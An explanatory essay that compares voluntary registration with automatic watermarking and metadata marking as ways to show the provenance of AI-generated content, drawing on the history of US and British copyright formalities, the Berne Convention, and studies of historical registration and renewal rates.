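# Opt-in registration and automatic marking as ways to establish the provenance of AI-generated content

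## What is the difference between registering a work and marking it automatically?

The provenance of a picture, text, recording or video is the record of who or what made it, when, and what has happened to it since. Publishers and authors long kept such records mainly to settle who owned a work. Generative AI, software that produces new images, text or sound at a user's request, has added another reason to keep them. People now want to know whether a machine made a work, and they often can't tell by examining it closely.

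In opt-in registration, a record exists only if someone chooses to file it, whether or not the law rewards filing. Copyright law relied on such filings for nearly three centuries and then largely gave them up. In automatic marking, the user makes no such choice, because the generating tool attaches a sign of AI origin to every output. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, European Union law has required these marks from companies that supply generative AI since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December.

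Self-declaration falls somewhere between registration and automatic marking. The person who uses or publishes content states that AI made some or all of it. Like an automatic mark, the statement concerns AI's role in making the content, but someone has to choose to make it, as with registration.

### The basic terms

Lawmakers use the vocabulary loosely. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, read 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU. They found "watermarking" used for anything from one kind of hidden signal to every method of tracing origin, and five bills used the word with no definition at all. ("Provenance" was the happy exception. Nearly everyone meant the same thing by it.)

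Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date and camera model that a phone writes into a photograph. Anyone with the right software can edit ordinary metadata. Content Credentials are metadata with a cryptographic signature. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), explains that altering signed metadata invalidates the signature. Someone can still remove the metadata entirely, simply by taking a screenshot.

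A watermark is a signal, usually imperceptible, placed in the pixels, sound or word choice of the content itself, where a matching detector can find it. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes watermarks from metadata on this basis. By late 2025, Google had put its SynthID watermark in more than ten billion images and video frames, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

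Fingerprinting software computes a short code from the content without adding anything to the file. A later copy produces the same code, or one close enough to match even after light editing. The code is useful only if someone stored it beforehand, so fingerprints need a provenance registry, which is a database of records about content that can be searched by identifier or by fingerprint. An AI company could in principle keep such a database of everything its models produce. NIST raises this idea in a footnote and adds that nobody had studied it much.

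Finally, a label is a notice of AI origin that viewers can see. A picture without one can carry a watermark and signed metadata and still look like any other picture.

### Four choices that separate the systems

Fábrega and colleagues classify the bills they study by who must do what, to which content, when, and under what penalty. Four questions matter most when comparing a register with an automatic mark: who must act, when they must act, where the record is kept, and what happens if nobody makes one.

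The number of people a regulator has to watch depends largely on who must act. EU law distinguishes the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Of the 43 texts that Fábrega and colleagues read, most of them bills that never passed, 26 put the duty to disclose on users of AI tools and 14 put it on providers. A duty on users covers an enormous number of people, most of them unknown to any regulator, and raises difficult questions about anonymity and free expression. Providers are far fewer, but it is less clear who holds the duty when one organisation releases a model for anyone to download and another runs a modified copy.

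The later a record is made, the less the person making it may know about how the work was produced. NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. At creation, the tool, its version and the time are available to record. By publication, someone has to remember which parts came from a machine, and may never have known. For example, phone cameras routinely use AI to brighten or sharpen a photograph without notifying the owner. In the United States, a copyright owner may register a work at any point before the copyright expires, which can be decades after anyone could check the details.

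A record kept in the file goes with each copy until something strips it out. Keeping the record in a register preserves it whatever happens to the copy, but the viewer has to know that the register exists and have something to search it with. Designers can combine the two methods. Young and colleagues favour a watermark that carries an identifier, so that a viewer whose copy has lost its Content Credentials can fetch them from a database.

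In *With Untired Spirits and Formal Constancy*, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg distinguishes formalities from declaratory measures. A formality is an act, such as registration, on which the existence or enforcement of copyright depends. A declaratory measure only tells the public who claims what. Ginsburg prefers declaratory measures, but she acknowledges the worry that only the threat of losing rights will get people to supply the information. AI marking has no close equivalent of that threat. People can display, sell and share an unmarked AI picture as easily as a marked one, and somebody must identify the company or person responsible before any penalty can be imposed.

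The table sets out how three working systems make these choices.

| | US copyright register | "AI-generated" box on a stock-picture site | Mark added by the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The copyright owner | The person submitting the picture | The company running the generator |
| When | Any time before the copyright expires | At upload | At creation |
| Where the record sits | A public government database | The site's own listing | In the file and in the pixels |
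| If nobody acts | The owner keeps the copyright but cannot sue over a US work | The submitter breaks the site's rules | The company breaks the law, where a law requires marking |

### One picture, three records

Suppose an illustrator asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded harbour town, repaints the figures by hand and puts the result up for sale. A year later, a teacher finds it online and wonders where it came from and whether the flood happened.

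In the first version of the story, the illustrator registers the picture. That takes an application, a fee and a copy of the work, known as the deposit. The public record then shows the author, the owner, the title, the year of creation, any date of publication and the type of authorship, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Overview of the Registration Process* (2017). A specialist at the Office checks whether the work is eligible, but applicants generally don't have to supply documents to support their statements. The teacher can search for the entry in the online database that the Office made its official record in June 2025, but needs a name or a title because nothing in the picture points to the entry. The entry shows who claims the picture and whom to ask for permission to use it. It shows the machine's part in making the picture only if the illustrator disclosed it. US copyright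 protects human authorship, so the illustrator should have excluded the generated parts from the claim, and the entry would show that exclusion if the illustrator was honest.

In the second version, the illustrator uploads the picture to Adobe Stock, a site that licenses images. Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* requires contributors to tick a box reading "Created using generative AI tools" for anything made wholly or partly with such tools, with different rules for minor edits. Contributors once had to put "generative AI" in the title or keywords as well. Adobe dropped that requirement once the customer site had its own AI notice and search filter, according to *Update to metadata requirements for generative AI content* (MatHayward, 2023), a staff post on its forum. Adobe now tells contributors to keep those words out of the title, so disclosure depends largely on the box. A teacher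 who finds the listing learns that AI had some part in the picture, but not which tool was used or whether it produced the whole town or one cloud. A teacher who finds the picture on somebody's blog doesn't see the listing. If the illustrator left the box empty, the listing doesn't show that a disclosure is missing.

In the third version, the illustrator does nothing about provenance. ChatGPT writes signed metadata into the file and a SynthID watermark into the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced this combination in May. There is still no visible label unless the user asks for one in the prompt. The teacher may see a notice if the platform reads the metadata and chooses to display one, but this is far from certain. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes images from Meta's generator that Instagram recognised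 as AI-made but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Failing that, the teacher can upload the picture to OpenAI's checking page. If the watermark survived the repainting, the page reports that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. If the metadata survived too, the page can also show which service made the file and when. OpenAI explains to users that the result does not identify who made the picture or why. The result also does not guarantee that the content is accurate. If the page finds nothing, the teacher has learned very little. The watermark and metadata may have been lost, or the picture may have come from another company's generator, which the page is not designed to detect.

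So the register is the best evidence of who owns a picture, while the generator's mark is the best evidence that AI was used. Neither record can establish whether the harbour flooded. The mark comes closest, because a picture that ChatGPT invented is not a photograph of a flood, but the same mark can appear on a genuine photograph that someone edited with ChatGPT. Even if the picture was invented, the harbour may still have flooded.

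### Who gains from the record

The larger difference is in who wants the record to exist. Copyright owners register works for their own benefit, and the public gets information as a by-product. Registration allows the owner of a US work to sue for infringement. An owner who registers before an infringement begins, or within three months of publication, can also claim attorney's fees and statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of a loss. If the owner registers within five years of publication, the certificate is presumptive evidence that the copyright is valid.

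Registering a work as AI-generated only hurts someone who wants to pass it off as human work. A buyer who wanted a hand-painted harbour walks away, or a reader stops believing that a fabricated flood happened. Even Adobe Stock, which allows the sale of AI pictures, excludes those declared as AI-generated from its "Illustrative Editorial" category, which is reserved for authentic, unmodified depictions of real subjects. A seller who doesn't declare that a picture is AI-generated can still offer it there.

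The central problem with applying the copyright model to AI seems to be that a voluntary register would fill up with entries from people who don't mind being in it, and would lack the content that viewers most need to know about. Stronger rewards for registering would help only if they outweighed what people gain by deceiving viewers, and it is hard to think of a reward that would.

Automatic marking gets around the user's incentive by not consulting the user, but it still depends on the provider's incentive. In a survey that Fábrega and colleagues cite, 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its outputs carried a watermark. OpenAI had built a watermark for text but decided against deploying it, citing false alarms, stigma for non-native speakers who write with AI, and easy removal. It is plausible but speculative that users' dislike also counted. OpenAI changed its position because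 of the law, saying in October 2026 that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply with the EU's AI Act.

Many other image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out, so a determined deceiver can use one of those. But automatic marking still requires the deceiver to find such a tool or strip the mark, whereas under self-declaration they only have to leave the work undeclared.

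### Proving that content is synthetic, and proving that it is authentic

This changes when the goal is to prove that content is real. A news photographer wants viewers to know where a picture came from, and a court clerk who publishes a transcript wants readers to know where it came from. Much like copyright owners, they benefit from the record, so they have reason to make it voluntarily.

The same technology can be used to show that content is authentic or to disclose that it was made with AI. NIST notes that provenance data can record a synthetic or a non-synthetic origin, and it uses the term "content authentication" only for showing that content is authentic. Microsoft's early work on what became Content Credentials was meant to certify genuine news reports and videos, and disclosure of AI content came later. Cameras such as the Leica M11-P and the Nikon Z6 III now have Content Credentials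 built in.

A valid AI mark is evidence that a machine helped make a picture, and a valid camera signature supports the claim that a particular device recorded the scene. A picture with neither could still be AI-generated or a real photograph. A detector that guesses from the look of an image does not solve this problem. Gowal and colleagues stress that detecting AI content differs from establishing provenance, since even a perfect detector would usually leave the specific origin unknown.

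Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to outgrow authentic media eventually, with most content a mixture of the two, and they conclude that the priority must be "certifying reality itself." The incentives give that conclusion decent support, because a signature on one genuine photograph is useful even if few other photographs have one, whereas AI marks let viewers trust unmarked pictures only when nearly every generator adds them and nearly every mark survives. The burden falls on people whose genuine pictures carry no signature, because they own an older camera or because a platform stripped the data on upload. Young and colleagues share this concern and ask the industry to find ways of displaying provenance that do not discredit genuine pictures without it.

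## How did copyright registration work, and why was it dropped?

Copyright registration grew out of a book in which members of the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, entered the titles they claimed. In 1710 *An Act for the Encouragement of Learning*, better known as the Statute of Anne, opened that book to anyone who owned the rights in a new work.

The Act gave authors, or whoever had bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for fourteen years. Before publication the owner paid sixpence to enter the title at Stationers' Hall, where any bookseller could check the register for free. Parliament said it required registration because people might otherwise break the law through ignorance. The register was meant to warn other printers, and it did not record how a book was written.

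Owners lost fairly little by not entering a book in the register. They could not claim the Act's special penalties, under which an infringer gave up the pirated copies and paid a penny a sheet, but they kept the copyright. Van Gompel's history of formalities in Europe, *Les formalités sont mortes, vive les formalités!*, reports that in *Beckford v. Hood* (1798) the Court of King's Bench let an author sue for damages over a book that nobody had entered. There was a separate duty to deliver nine copies for libraries, and breaching it led to a fine but not to loss of copyright.

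British judges were much stricter about engravings. In *Newton v. Cowie*, the Court of Common Pleas held that an engraving without the owner's name and the date of publication had no copyright. Van Gompel explains that books routinely carried names and dates anyway, but a rival looking at an unmarked engraving couldn't tell whether copying it would infringe anyone's rights, or whose. This is an early argument for putting the record on the object.

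### The American system

Congress borrowed most of the British scheme in 1790. *Commentary on the Copyright Act 1790* (Bracha, 2008) finds the two laws so alike that the American drafters probably worked from a version of the British one. Parliament had worried that the clerk of the Stationers' Company might refuse to register outsiders' claims, so it let outsiders advertise their claims in the *Gazette* instead. The first American bill kept a similar procedure, although the United States had no Stationers' Company.

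Under the U.S. *Copyright Act of 1790*, an author had to deposit a printed copy of the title with the clerk of the local federal district court before publication. The clerk copied it into a record book for sixty cents. Within two months, the author had to start publishing that record in a newspaper, where it ran for four weeks. The author also had to send a copy of the work to the Secretary of State within six months of publication. To renew the copyright for a second fourteen-year term, a living author had to record and advertise the title again during the last six months of the first term.

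John Barry, a Philadelphia schoolmaster, registered the first work, a spelling book, nine days after George Washington signed the Act. No complete copy survives, but the Library of Congress has the title page and two pages of text that Barry deposited, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *U.S. Copyright Beginnings*.

Congress explicitly denied the Act's benefits only to authors who skipped the first step, recording the title. But in 1824 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that owners who missed the Act's other requirements had no protection either (Patry, 1994, *Copyright Law and Practice*). An American author could therefore lose a copyright by failing to place a newspaper advertisement, whereas a British author who had filed nothing could still sue.

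Congress began requiring a copyright notice on published works in 1802. At first, a book had to reprint the court's full record of its registration on or just after the title page. In 1831, Congress cut this to a single sentence and made it clear that owners who left it out had no protection. Anyone who printed a false notice owed $100, half of which went to whoever brought the case.

In 1846 Congress required copyright owners to deposit extra copies with the Smithsonian Institution and the Library of Congress, but it set no penalty, and a court ruled that ignoring the duty did not invalidate the copyright. Congress repealed the requirement in 1859. It brought back deposit at the Library in 1865, and this time an owner who ignored a written demand for a month would lose the exclusive right. Two years later the Librarian, Ainsworth Spofford, complained that publishers still weren't sending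 their books, and Congress added a $25 fine.

### One office from 1870

Until 1870, separate district courts kept the original registers. Congress then moved all copyright business to the Library of Congress, over the objections of authors and publishers. Under the 1870 Act, reprinted in *Copyright Enactments Prior to the 1909 Act*, the owner mailed in a printed title before publication, with a fifty-cent recording fee, and two copies of the work within ten days after publication. Postage for deposits was free.

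Registrations rose sharply, and Spofford reported spending more than half of the working day on them. Many were for commercial labels on manufactured goods. Spofford argued that these weren't the writings of authors, and in 1874 Congress moved their registration to the Patent Office. The central register was easier to use, which also made it easier to fill with material it wasn't meant to record.

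The deadlines tightened as well. From 1891 the copies had to be delivered to the Library or mailed by the day of publication. In 1893 Congress passed an amnesty for owners who had missed the deadline, provided that their copies arrived by 1 March, which Patry notes was two days before the law took effect.

*An Act to Amend and Consolidate the Acts Respecting Copyright* (U.S. Congress, 1909) created the last of the old systems. Copyright in a published work now began when the work was published with a proper notice, so the filing came afterwards. Suppose a novelist published a book on 1 May 1920. Every copy needed the word "Copyright" or "Copr.", the owner's name and the year, on the title page or the page after it. If the publisher left the notice off the whole edition, the novel had no copyright. Accidentally omitting it from particular copies didn't void the copyright, but the novelist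 couldn't collect damages from an innocent copier misled by the omission.

The novelist then had to send two copies "promptly" to the Copyright Office with a claim of copyright. The novelist could not sue for infringement without depositing them, but could still sue after depositing them late. In *Washingtonian Publishing Co. v. Pearson* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a publisher kept the right to sue despite depositing copies fourteen months after publication and six months after the infringement. But if the Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, formally demanded the copies, an owner in most of the United States who ignored the demand for three months owed $100 plus twice the book's retail price, and lost the copyright.

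Finally, the copyright lasted 28 years and could be renewed for another 28. The novelist, or a surviving spouse or child, had to register the renewal between 1 May 1947 and 1 May 1948. If the form arrived a week late, the renewal was invalid and anyone could print the novel.

The table gives the cost of leaving out each step under the four main laws.

| Omitted step | Britain, 1710 | United States, 1790 | United States, 1870 | United States, 1909 |
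|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No claim to the Act's special penalties | No copyright | No copyright | No lawsuit until the owner registers |
| Notice on copies | Not required for books | Not required until 1802, then no copyright | No lawsuit | No copyright, with some relief for accidents |
| Deposit of copies | £5 per copy, plus its value | No stated penalty, but courts treated it as a condition | No copyright, and a $25 fine | No lawsuit until deposit; fine and loss of copyright after an ignored demand |
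| Renewal | No filing needed | Copyright ends after 14 years | Copyright ends after 28 years | Copyright ends after 28 years |

### Why the Berne countries banned formalities

Registering under one national system was a nuisance, and authors who wanted protection abroad had to deal with many, each with its own register, deadlines and number of copies to deposit. Ginsburg's *Berne-Forbidden Formalities and Mass Digitization* traces the campaign against this to an 1858 congress in Brussels, where authors asked for protection everywhere once they had met the rules at home. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, adopted that approach in 1886.

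The compromise worked badly because authors found it hard to prove to a foreign court that they had complied with their own country's law. At Berlin in 1908, the member states replaced it with a ban on formalities for foreign authors. The rule is now in Article 5(2), which says that "the enjoyment and the exercise" of an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality." Enjoyment means the existence and scope of the rights, and exercise means their enforcement. A country therefore can't require a foreign author to register in order to get copyright or to enforce it in court.

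The second half of the ban matters because courts had trouble separating the existence of a copyright from its enforcement. The French law of 1793 only barred authors who hadn't deposited copies from suing, yet French courts repeatedly treated deposit as the source of the right. Scholars still disagree about what the courts finally decided. Van Gompel reads an 1834 ruling of the Court of Cassation as making the right void without deposit, while Ginsburg cites the same ruling as a rejection of that view.

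The recorded reasons for abolishing formalities under the Berne Convention were practical. Van Gompel found no argument in the proceedings of the conferences that shaped the treaty that formalities should be abolished because authors own their work by nature, although people often give this as the reason. This weakens the idea that registration is incompatible with authors' rights, though ideas about authorship did help to soften formalities in French and German domestic law.

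Berne lets a country impose formalities on its own authors, but most members soon dropped those too. *Copyright Formalities in the Internet Age* (van Gompel, 2013) dates abolition to 1901 and 1907 in Germany (for different kinds of work), 1911 in the United Kingdom, 1912 in the Netherlands and 1925 in France. Berne's ban has since become very hard to undo, because any revision needs unanimity and two later treaties repeat the rule. One of them, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), lets governments bring complaints against each other.

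### The American retreat

The United States stayed out of Berne for a century, largely because it insisted on the formalities that the treaty forbade. It began to drop them with the Copyright Act of 1976. For works created from 1978 on, copyright begins when the author fixes the work in tangible form, and it lasts for a single term without renewal. Notice became optional in 1989, when the country joined Berne. Works from before 1978 still had two terms, but Congress made their renewal automatic in 1992.

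van Gompel attributes the 1989 change entirely to the treaty. But Americans had grown unhappy with the old rules for their own reasons, much of it from experience of rigid procedures, as Phenomenal World (2019) describes. Reese (2015), in *Optional Copyright Renewal*, names accidental forfeiture as one of renewal's biggest problems, citing the House of Representatives' report on the 1976 Act. In 1986 the Columbia law professor John Kernochan called forfeiture "barbaric", since a clerical mistake could wipe out the value of years of work. It seems likely that Berne settled the date and the details of a change that many American lawyers already wanted.

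Some of the old requirements survive in the United States. Only US works must be registered before their owners can sue, but statutory damages and attorney's fees depend on timely registration for foreign works too. The United States also kept a filing duty for certain foreign works whose lapsed copyrights it restored. Their owners must give notice before enforcing their rights against people who had been using the works in good faith.

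### Should formalities come back?

By the early 2000s some scholars thought the retreat from formalities had gone too far. Sprigman's *Reform(aliz)ing copyright* makes the best-known case. It describes a move from "conditional" copyright, which owners had to claim, to "unconditional" copyright, which everyone gets. Most works have little or no commercial value, and many successful ones soon lose theirs. Under the old system these works became free to use because nobody registered or renewed them. Now they stay under copyright, and finding the owner to ask permission can cost more than the use is worth. Formalities also produced a public record of who owned what, which made licences cheaper to arrange.

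Sprigman doesn't want the 1909 rules back, partly because they would breach the Berne Convention. A later article, *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities*, proposes a "new-style" formality that limits remedies but leaves the copyright intact. Suppose an advertiser uses a photograph without permission and makes $50,000 from it, when a licence would have cost $500. A photographer who had registered could stop the campaign and claim the profits. One who hadn't could still sue, but would collect only the $500.

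This pushes photographers fairly hard to register. Apart from legal costs, an advertiser risks no more by using the picture without permission than by paying for it, and the photographer can't refuse. Whether Berne allows this depends on what counts as "exercise" of a right. Sprigman argues that the treaties leave countries largely free to decide which remedies to offer and on what terms. Ginsburg replies that Article 5(2) lets national law set the "means of redress" only if it respects the ban on formalities, so any remedy a country offers must be open to foreign authors who have filed nothing. TRIPS also requires countries to make injunctions available.

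The American rule that makes statutory damages conditional on registration may conflict with both treaties. Its defenders argue that neither treaty requires statutory damages, so a country that is free to abolish them can also attach conditions to them. In 2013 Ginsburg accepted that conditions on such extra remedies might be permissible, but by 2016 had concluded that the argument rested on "a fundamental fallacy", because Berne doesn't distinguish between basic and extra remedies. If so, the United States has been violating Berne since it joined. Ginsburg's reading seems stronger for injunctions, which TRIPS requires. It is less convincing for statutory damages, because the United States has applied its rule to foreign authors for more than 35 years.

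The two also disagree about what formalities are for. Ginsburg uses the distinction between formalities and declaratory measures to separate people who want a fuller public record from people who want to add works to the public domain, the stock of works that anyone may use. Ginsburg suspects that some reformers talk about the cost of finding owners when they really object to having to ask an owner at all. Ginsburg also points out that penalties for failing to file tend to hurt individual creators far more than companies.

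Ginsburg's own proposal puts the duty on the person acquiring a copyright, who would have to record the transfer at the Copyright Office for it to be valid. This should be lawful, because Berne mostly doesn't regulate ownership. Choosing the buyer is also clever, because the buyer has just paid for the copyright, has the paperwork and wants the transfer to be valid. Authors who never sell their rights would have nothing to file.

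Other proposals work around the treaty in similar ways. Reese would let authors choose a renewable copyright, with email reminders and a grace period for late forms. Van Gompel thinks new formalities could help people find owners, but sees many legal difficulties in using them to enlarge the public domain. Menell (2016) calls the Berne limits obsolete and argues that technology such as digital content recognition can largely solve the problem of tracing owners. Using such technology would bring copyright closer to the fingerprint registries suggested for AI content.

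### Would Berne limit a duty to mark AI output?

The practical complaints behind the Berne Convention's ban on formalities apply much less to automatic marking. At first, authors had to follow each country's procedure. Under the 1886 rules, they instead had to prove abroad that they had followed the procedure at home. When a generator marks every file, its users have no procedure to follow, and the mark serves as proof if it survives. But the treaty has no exception for convenient formalities, so whether the ban covers automatic marking is still a legal question.

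In Ginsburg's account of Article 5(2), a rule is a forbidden formality if a foreign author who fails to comply loses the copyright, part of its scope or a remedy for infringement. General requirements that apply to every kind of lawsuit, such as court fees, are allowed.

A law that fines an AI company for releasing unmarked pictures easily passes this test, because whoever made the picture keeps any copyright in it and can enforce it as before. Similarly, a British publisher in 1710 could owe £5 for failing to supply a library copy and still keep the copyright in the book. In the United States, a picture with no human author has no copyright to lose.

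The Berne Convention would become an obstacle if lawmakers, frustrated by evasion, decided that nobody could enforce copyright in an AI-assisted picture unless it carried a mark. An illustrator who repaints the figures in a generated harbour scene has a copyright in those figures. Making that copyright depend on a mark would be a formality, which Berne forbids for foreign illustrators, even though the generator normally adds the mark. A government could impose the rule on its own illustrators, but they would object to being treated worse than foreigners, and some could avoid it by publishing first in another country. Sprigman and Ginsburg's dispute would extend to a milder rule that let owners of unmarked pictures sue but not recover the infringer's profits.

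Courts have more freedom than legislatures here. Under Berne, authors must still prove their case, and Ginsburg stresses that a plaintiff must show who created the work and that it is original. A judge could ask the illustrator which parts a person painted and treat a surviving AI mark as evidence. A legislature could probably also reward honest disclosure by presuming that a registered statement about AI use is true unless someone disproves it, since Ginsburg accepts such advantages as an incentive to register.

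Berne therefore lets governments require AI marks and punish companies that omit them. But for foreign works, it rules out loss of copyright, the harshest penalty in the old American system.

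## How many copyright owners registered and renewed?

Most American copyright owners skipped at least one filing, even when they could lose the copyright by doing so. The size of that majority depends heavily on what one counts as a work, and at least one famous figure comes from a faulty count.

Americans made at least 659 copyright registrations from 1790 to 1800, equal to about 3% of the 20,829 works published in that period. Maher (2005), in *Report of 1790-1800 Copyright Registrations Found to be "Old Works"*, takes the number of published works from Charles Evans's *American Bibliography*. The printed edition of the surviving federal records has at least 602 entries, and Maher found another 57 registrations in states that it leaves out, 41 of them in Connecticut. Evans listed pamphlets and periodicals too, so the share for books alone was probably higher. People often cite 556 registrations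 out of about 13,000 titles for the 1790s, or 4%, but both counts are probably too low.

### Registration before 1870

Until recently, nobody had yearly registration totals for the years before 1870, because local federal court clerks kept the records. Mostly IP History's *Counting Copyright Registrations Before 1870* (2020) explains how the legal scholar Zvi Rosen estimated them. A guide to the microfilmed ledgers lists the number of pages in each volume, 140,088 in all, and Rosen found 849 more pages in other collections. Clerks in busy districts used one printed form per page, and those in quiet districts wrote one or two entries per page by hand, so the page count is close to the number of registrations. It roughly supports a librarian's 1939 estimate of 150,000. Hundreds of registrations, possibly a few thousand, are still missing from places such as Maryland and Louisiana.

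By comparison, the Copyright Office registered 415,780 claims in fiscal 2025. At that pace, it would match the total from the first eighty years of American registration in less than five months.

A breakdown of copyright registrations survives for Massachusetts from 1800 to 1809. Authors made 180 of the 342 registrations, publishers and booksellers 105, and printers 30. The registrations included 53 works of theology, 50 books of sacred music and 32 on the English language, but only eight works of fiction and five of poetry. Hymn books and spelling books could sell for years, so people seem to have mostly registered works they expected to keep selling.

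*An Empirical Study of 225 Years of Copyright Registrations* (Rosen and Schwinn, 2020) combines the early estimates with the Copyright Office's later totals. Before 1909, registrations changed by a larger percentage than population and the size of the economy did. After the 1909 Act, they responded much less to both, perhaps partly because owners could now publish first and register later.

In 1831, Congress ended the duty to advertise each registration in a newspaper and doubled the first term of copyright to 28 years. Registrations went up. Rosen and Schwinn had expected the lighter paperwork to explain some of the increase, but Mostly IP History reports that the longer term accounted for it. Owners seem to have cared more about the benefits of registering than about the inconvenience.

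### How many owners renewed

Renewal is easier to measure than registration, because nobody could renew a copyright without having registered it. In *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, Landes and Posner (2003) divided each year's renewals by the number of registrations 28 years earlier and found that owners renewed fewer than 11% of the copyrights registered between 1883 and 1964. The yearly rate rose from 3% in 1914 to 22% in 1991, the last year before renewal became automatic. The rates before 1938 are slightly too low, because the Copyright Office's early registration totals include some renewals. Reese cites a Copyright Office study that found a rate below 15% in every year from 1910 to 1959.

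Landes and Posner use these rates to estimate how quickly copyrights lose their value. They assume that a constant fraction of copyrights becomes worthless each year and that owners renew the rest. If *G* is the number of registrations and *d* is the annual rate of loss, the number of renewals after 28 years is

*R* = *G* × e^(−28*d*)

In 1914 owners renewed 3.3% of the copyrights that were due, so *d* was about 12% a year and the average copyright had a commercial life of about eight years. In 1990 they renewed 22%, which gives a *d* of 5.4% and a life of about 18 years. These estimates assume that every owner who didn't renew had decided the copyright wasn't worth the trouble. If many forgot, copyrights kept their value for longer than the formula suggests.

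Renewal rates also differed widely between kinds of work. Up to 1969, owners renewed about 32% of copyrights in music, 8% in books and 3% in graphic art. A song can be reused in new recordings or as background music in films, whereas graphic art consisted largely of things like advertising layouts and fabric designs. Landes and Posner mention that 80% of the "books" were pamphlets, which may help explain the low rate for books.

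### The claim that owners renewed 7% of books

The same problem affects the best-known statistic on the subject. In 1961 Barbara Ringer of the Copyright Office published a study of works registered in fiscal 1932. She wrote that owners were renewing "only 7%" of books. Librarians, lawyers and guides to the public domain have repeated the number since, and many conclude that 93% of American books from 1923 to 1963 are free to use.

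Wilkin (2017), in *How Large Is the "Public Domain"?*, traced the calculation. Ringer's total was 3,942 renewals out of 57,065 registrations in "Class A", which the Office also called "books". Only 13,460 of those registrations were for what the Office called "books proper". The rest were 26,995 pamphlets and leaflets, 10,489 contributions to newspapers and periodicals, 4,784 foreign-language works printed abroad, and 1,337 temporary registrations for English books published abroad. Class A included both Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and a tobacco company's advertisement.

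Wilkin argued that owners had little reason to renew a leaflet, so most of the 3,942 renewals were probably for books proper. If all of them were, the renewal rate for books was 29%. That is the upper limit for 3,942 renewals, because owners must have renewed at least a few articles and foreign works.

Carlstone et al. counted renewals directly in *Copyright Renewal of U.S. Books Published in 1932*. The Copyright Office's 1932 catalogue of registrations listed what the Office considered "important books" in one volume, and pamphlets and most other Class A works in another. Carlstone et al. had the first volume transcribed and matched its registration numbers against Stanford University's database of renewals. Owners had renewed 2,489 of 8,967 American books, or 28%.

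They also divided renewals by the Office's annual totals for books proper, which gave a range of 26% to 33%. They prefer this range because the pamphlet volume also contained some books. But the renewals they used include some for pamphlets, and the totals for fiscal 1932 and 1933 differ by more than 2,600 books. The 28% figure seems more reliable because it comes from matching individual records, though it applies only to the books that the Office thought important.

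Two library projects cover longer periods. The New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) reports that owners renewed about 162,000 of 642,000 registered books, or 25%. The number of registered books is partly an estimate, because the Copyright Office merged its book and pamphlet catalogues in mid-1953. For 1953 to 1963, the library counted the renewals and assumed that they were 27% of registered books. Without those years, the library's table gives 86,978 renewals out of 362,807 registrations, or 24%. In Motherboard's *Librarians Are Finding Thousands Of Books No Longer Protected By Copyright Law* (2023), Greg Cram of the same library says owners did not renew 65% to 75% of books.

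The other project belongs to HathiTrust, a digital library run by research libraries. Two reviewers at different institutions checked the copyright of each book, and an expert settled any disagreement. Wilkin reports that of more than 300,000 American books from 1923 to 1963, about 50% were in the public domain and about 16% were still in copyright because someone had renewed them. The reviewers could not settle the rest, often because a book might contain material that belonged to somebody else. (Carlstone et al. give HathiTrust's renewal rate as 51%, which appears to be the share in the public domain.)

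The table compares the figures for 1932, the one year that all of these sources cover. The first two rows use the fiscal year.

| Source | What counts as a book | Renewed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer, as reported by Wilkin | Everything in Class A | 3,942 | 57,065 | 7% |
| Wilkin's upper limit | Books proper, if they received every renewal | 3,942 | 13,460 | 29% |
| Carlstone et al. | American books in the main catalogue volume | 2,489 | 8,967 | 28% |
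| New York Public Library | Books in that volume, including foreign ones | 2,677 | 12,557 | 21% |
| HathiTrust, as reported by Wilkin | American books in research libraries | 634 | 5,004 | 13% |

The New York Public Library's rate is probably lower than Carlstone et al.'s mainly because it includes foreign books. HathiTrust's rate is even lower, partly because its reviewers left about 31% of the books undecided. Among the books they settled by searching for a renewal, the rate was 19%. HathiTrust also starts from books on library shelves rather than from registrations, so its total includes any unregistered books.

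Owners probably renewed about a quarter of the American books they registered, several times the famous figure. In the New York Public Library's table, the renewal rate rises from about 17% for books registered in the mid-1920s to 35% for those registered in 1942, then falls to between 25% and 29% after World War II. Registrations fell sharply during the war, perhaps because publishers took fewer chances on books that would soon be forgotten.

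### What happened when filing became voluntary

Renewal became automatic in 1992, so owners no longer lost their copyright if they didn't file. They could still file, and those who did got a certificate that served as evidence that the copyright was valid, along with some extra control over films and other works based on the original. Comparing filings before and after the change is close to an experiment in how much filing had depended on the threat of losing the copyright.

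Landes and Posner estimate that renewals fell by about 50%, after allowing for fees, the long-term trend and the number of copyrights due for renewal. That may be a little high, because their estimates are on a logarithmic scale and convert to a drop of 47% in the simpler version of their model and 37% in the version that corrects for similarities between neighbouring years. The renewal fee also rose at about the same time, which makes its effect harder to separate out.

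Even so, at least half of the expected filings continued after the penalty had gone, which is more than one might expect from voluntary filing. But renewal was already uncommon. If owners would otherwise have renewed about 22% of copyrights, a fall of 37% to 50% leaves 11% to 14%. The owners who still filed probably had copyrights that still earned money and that they might need to defend in court.

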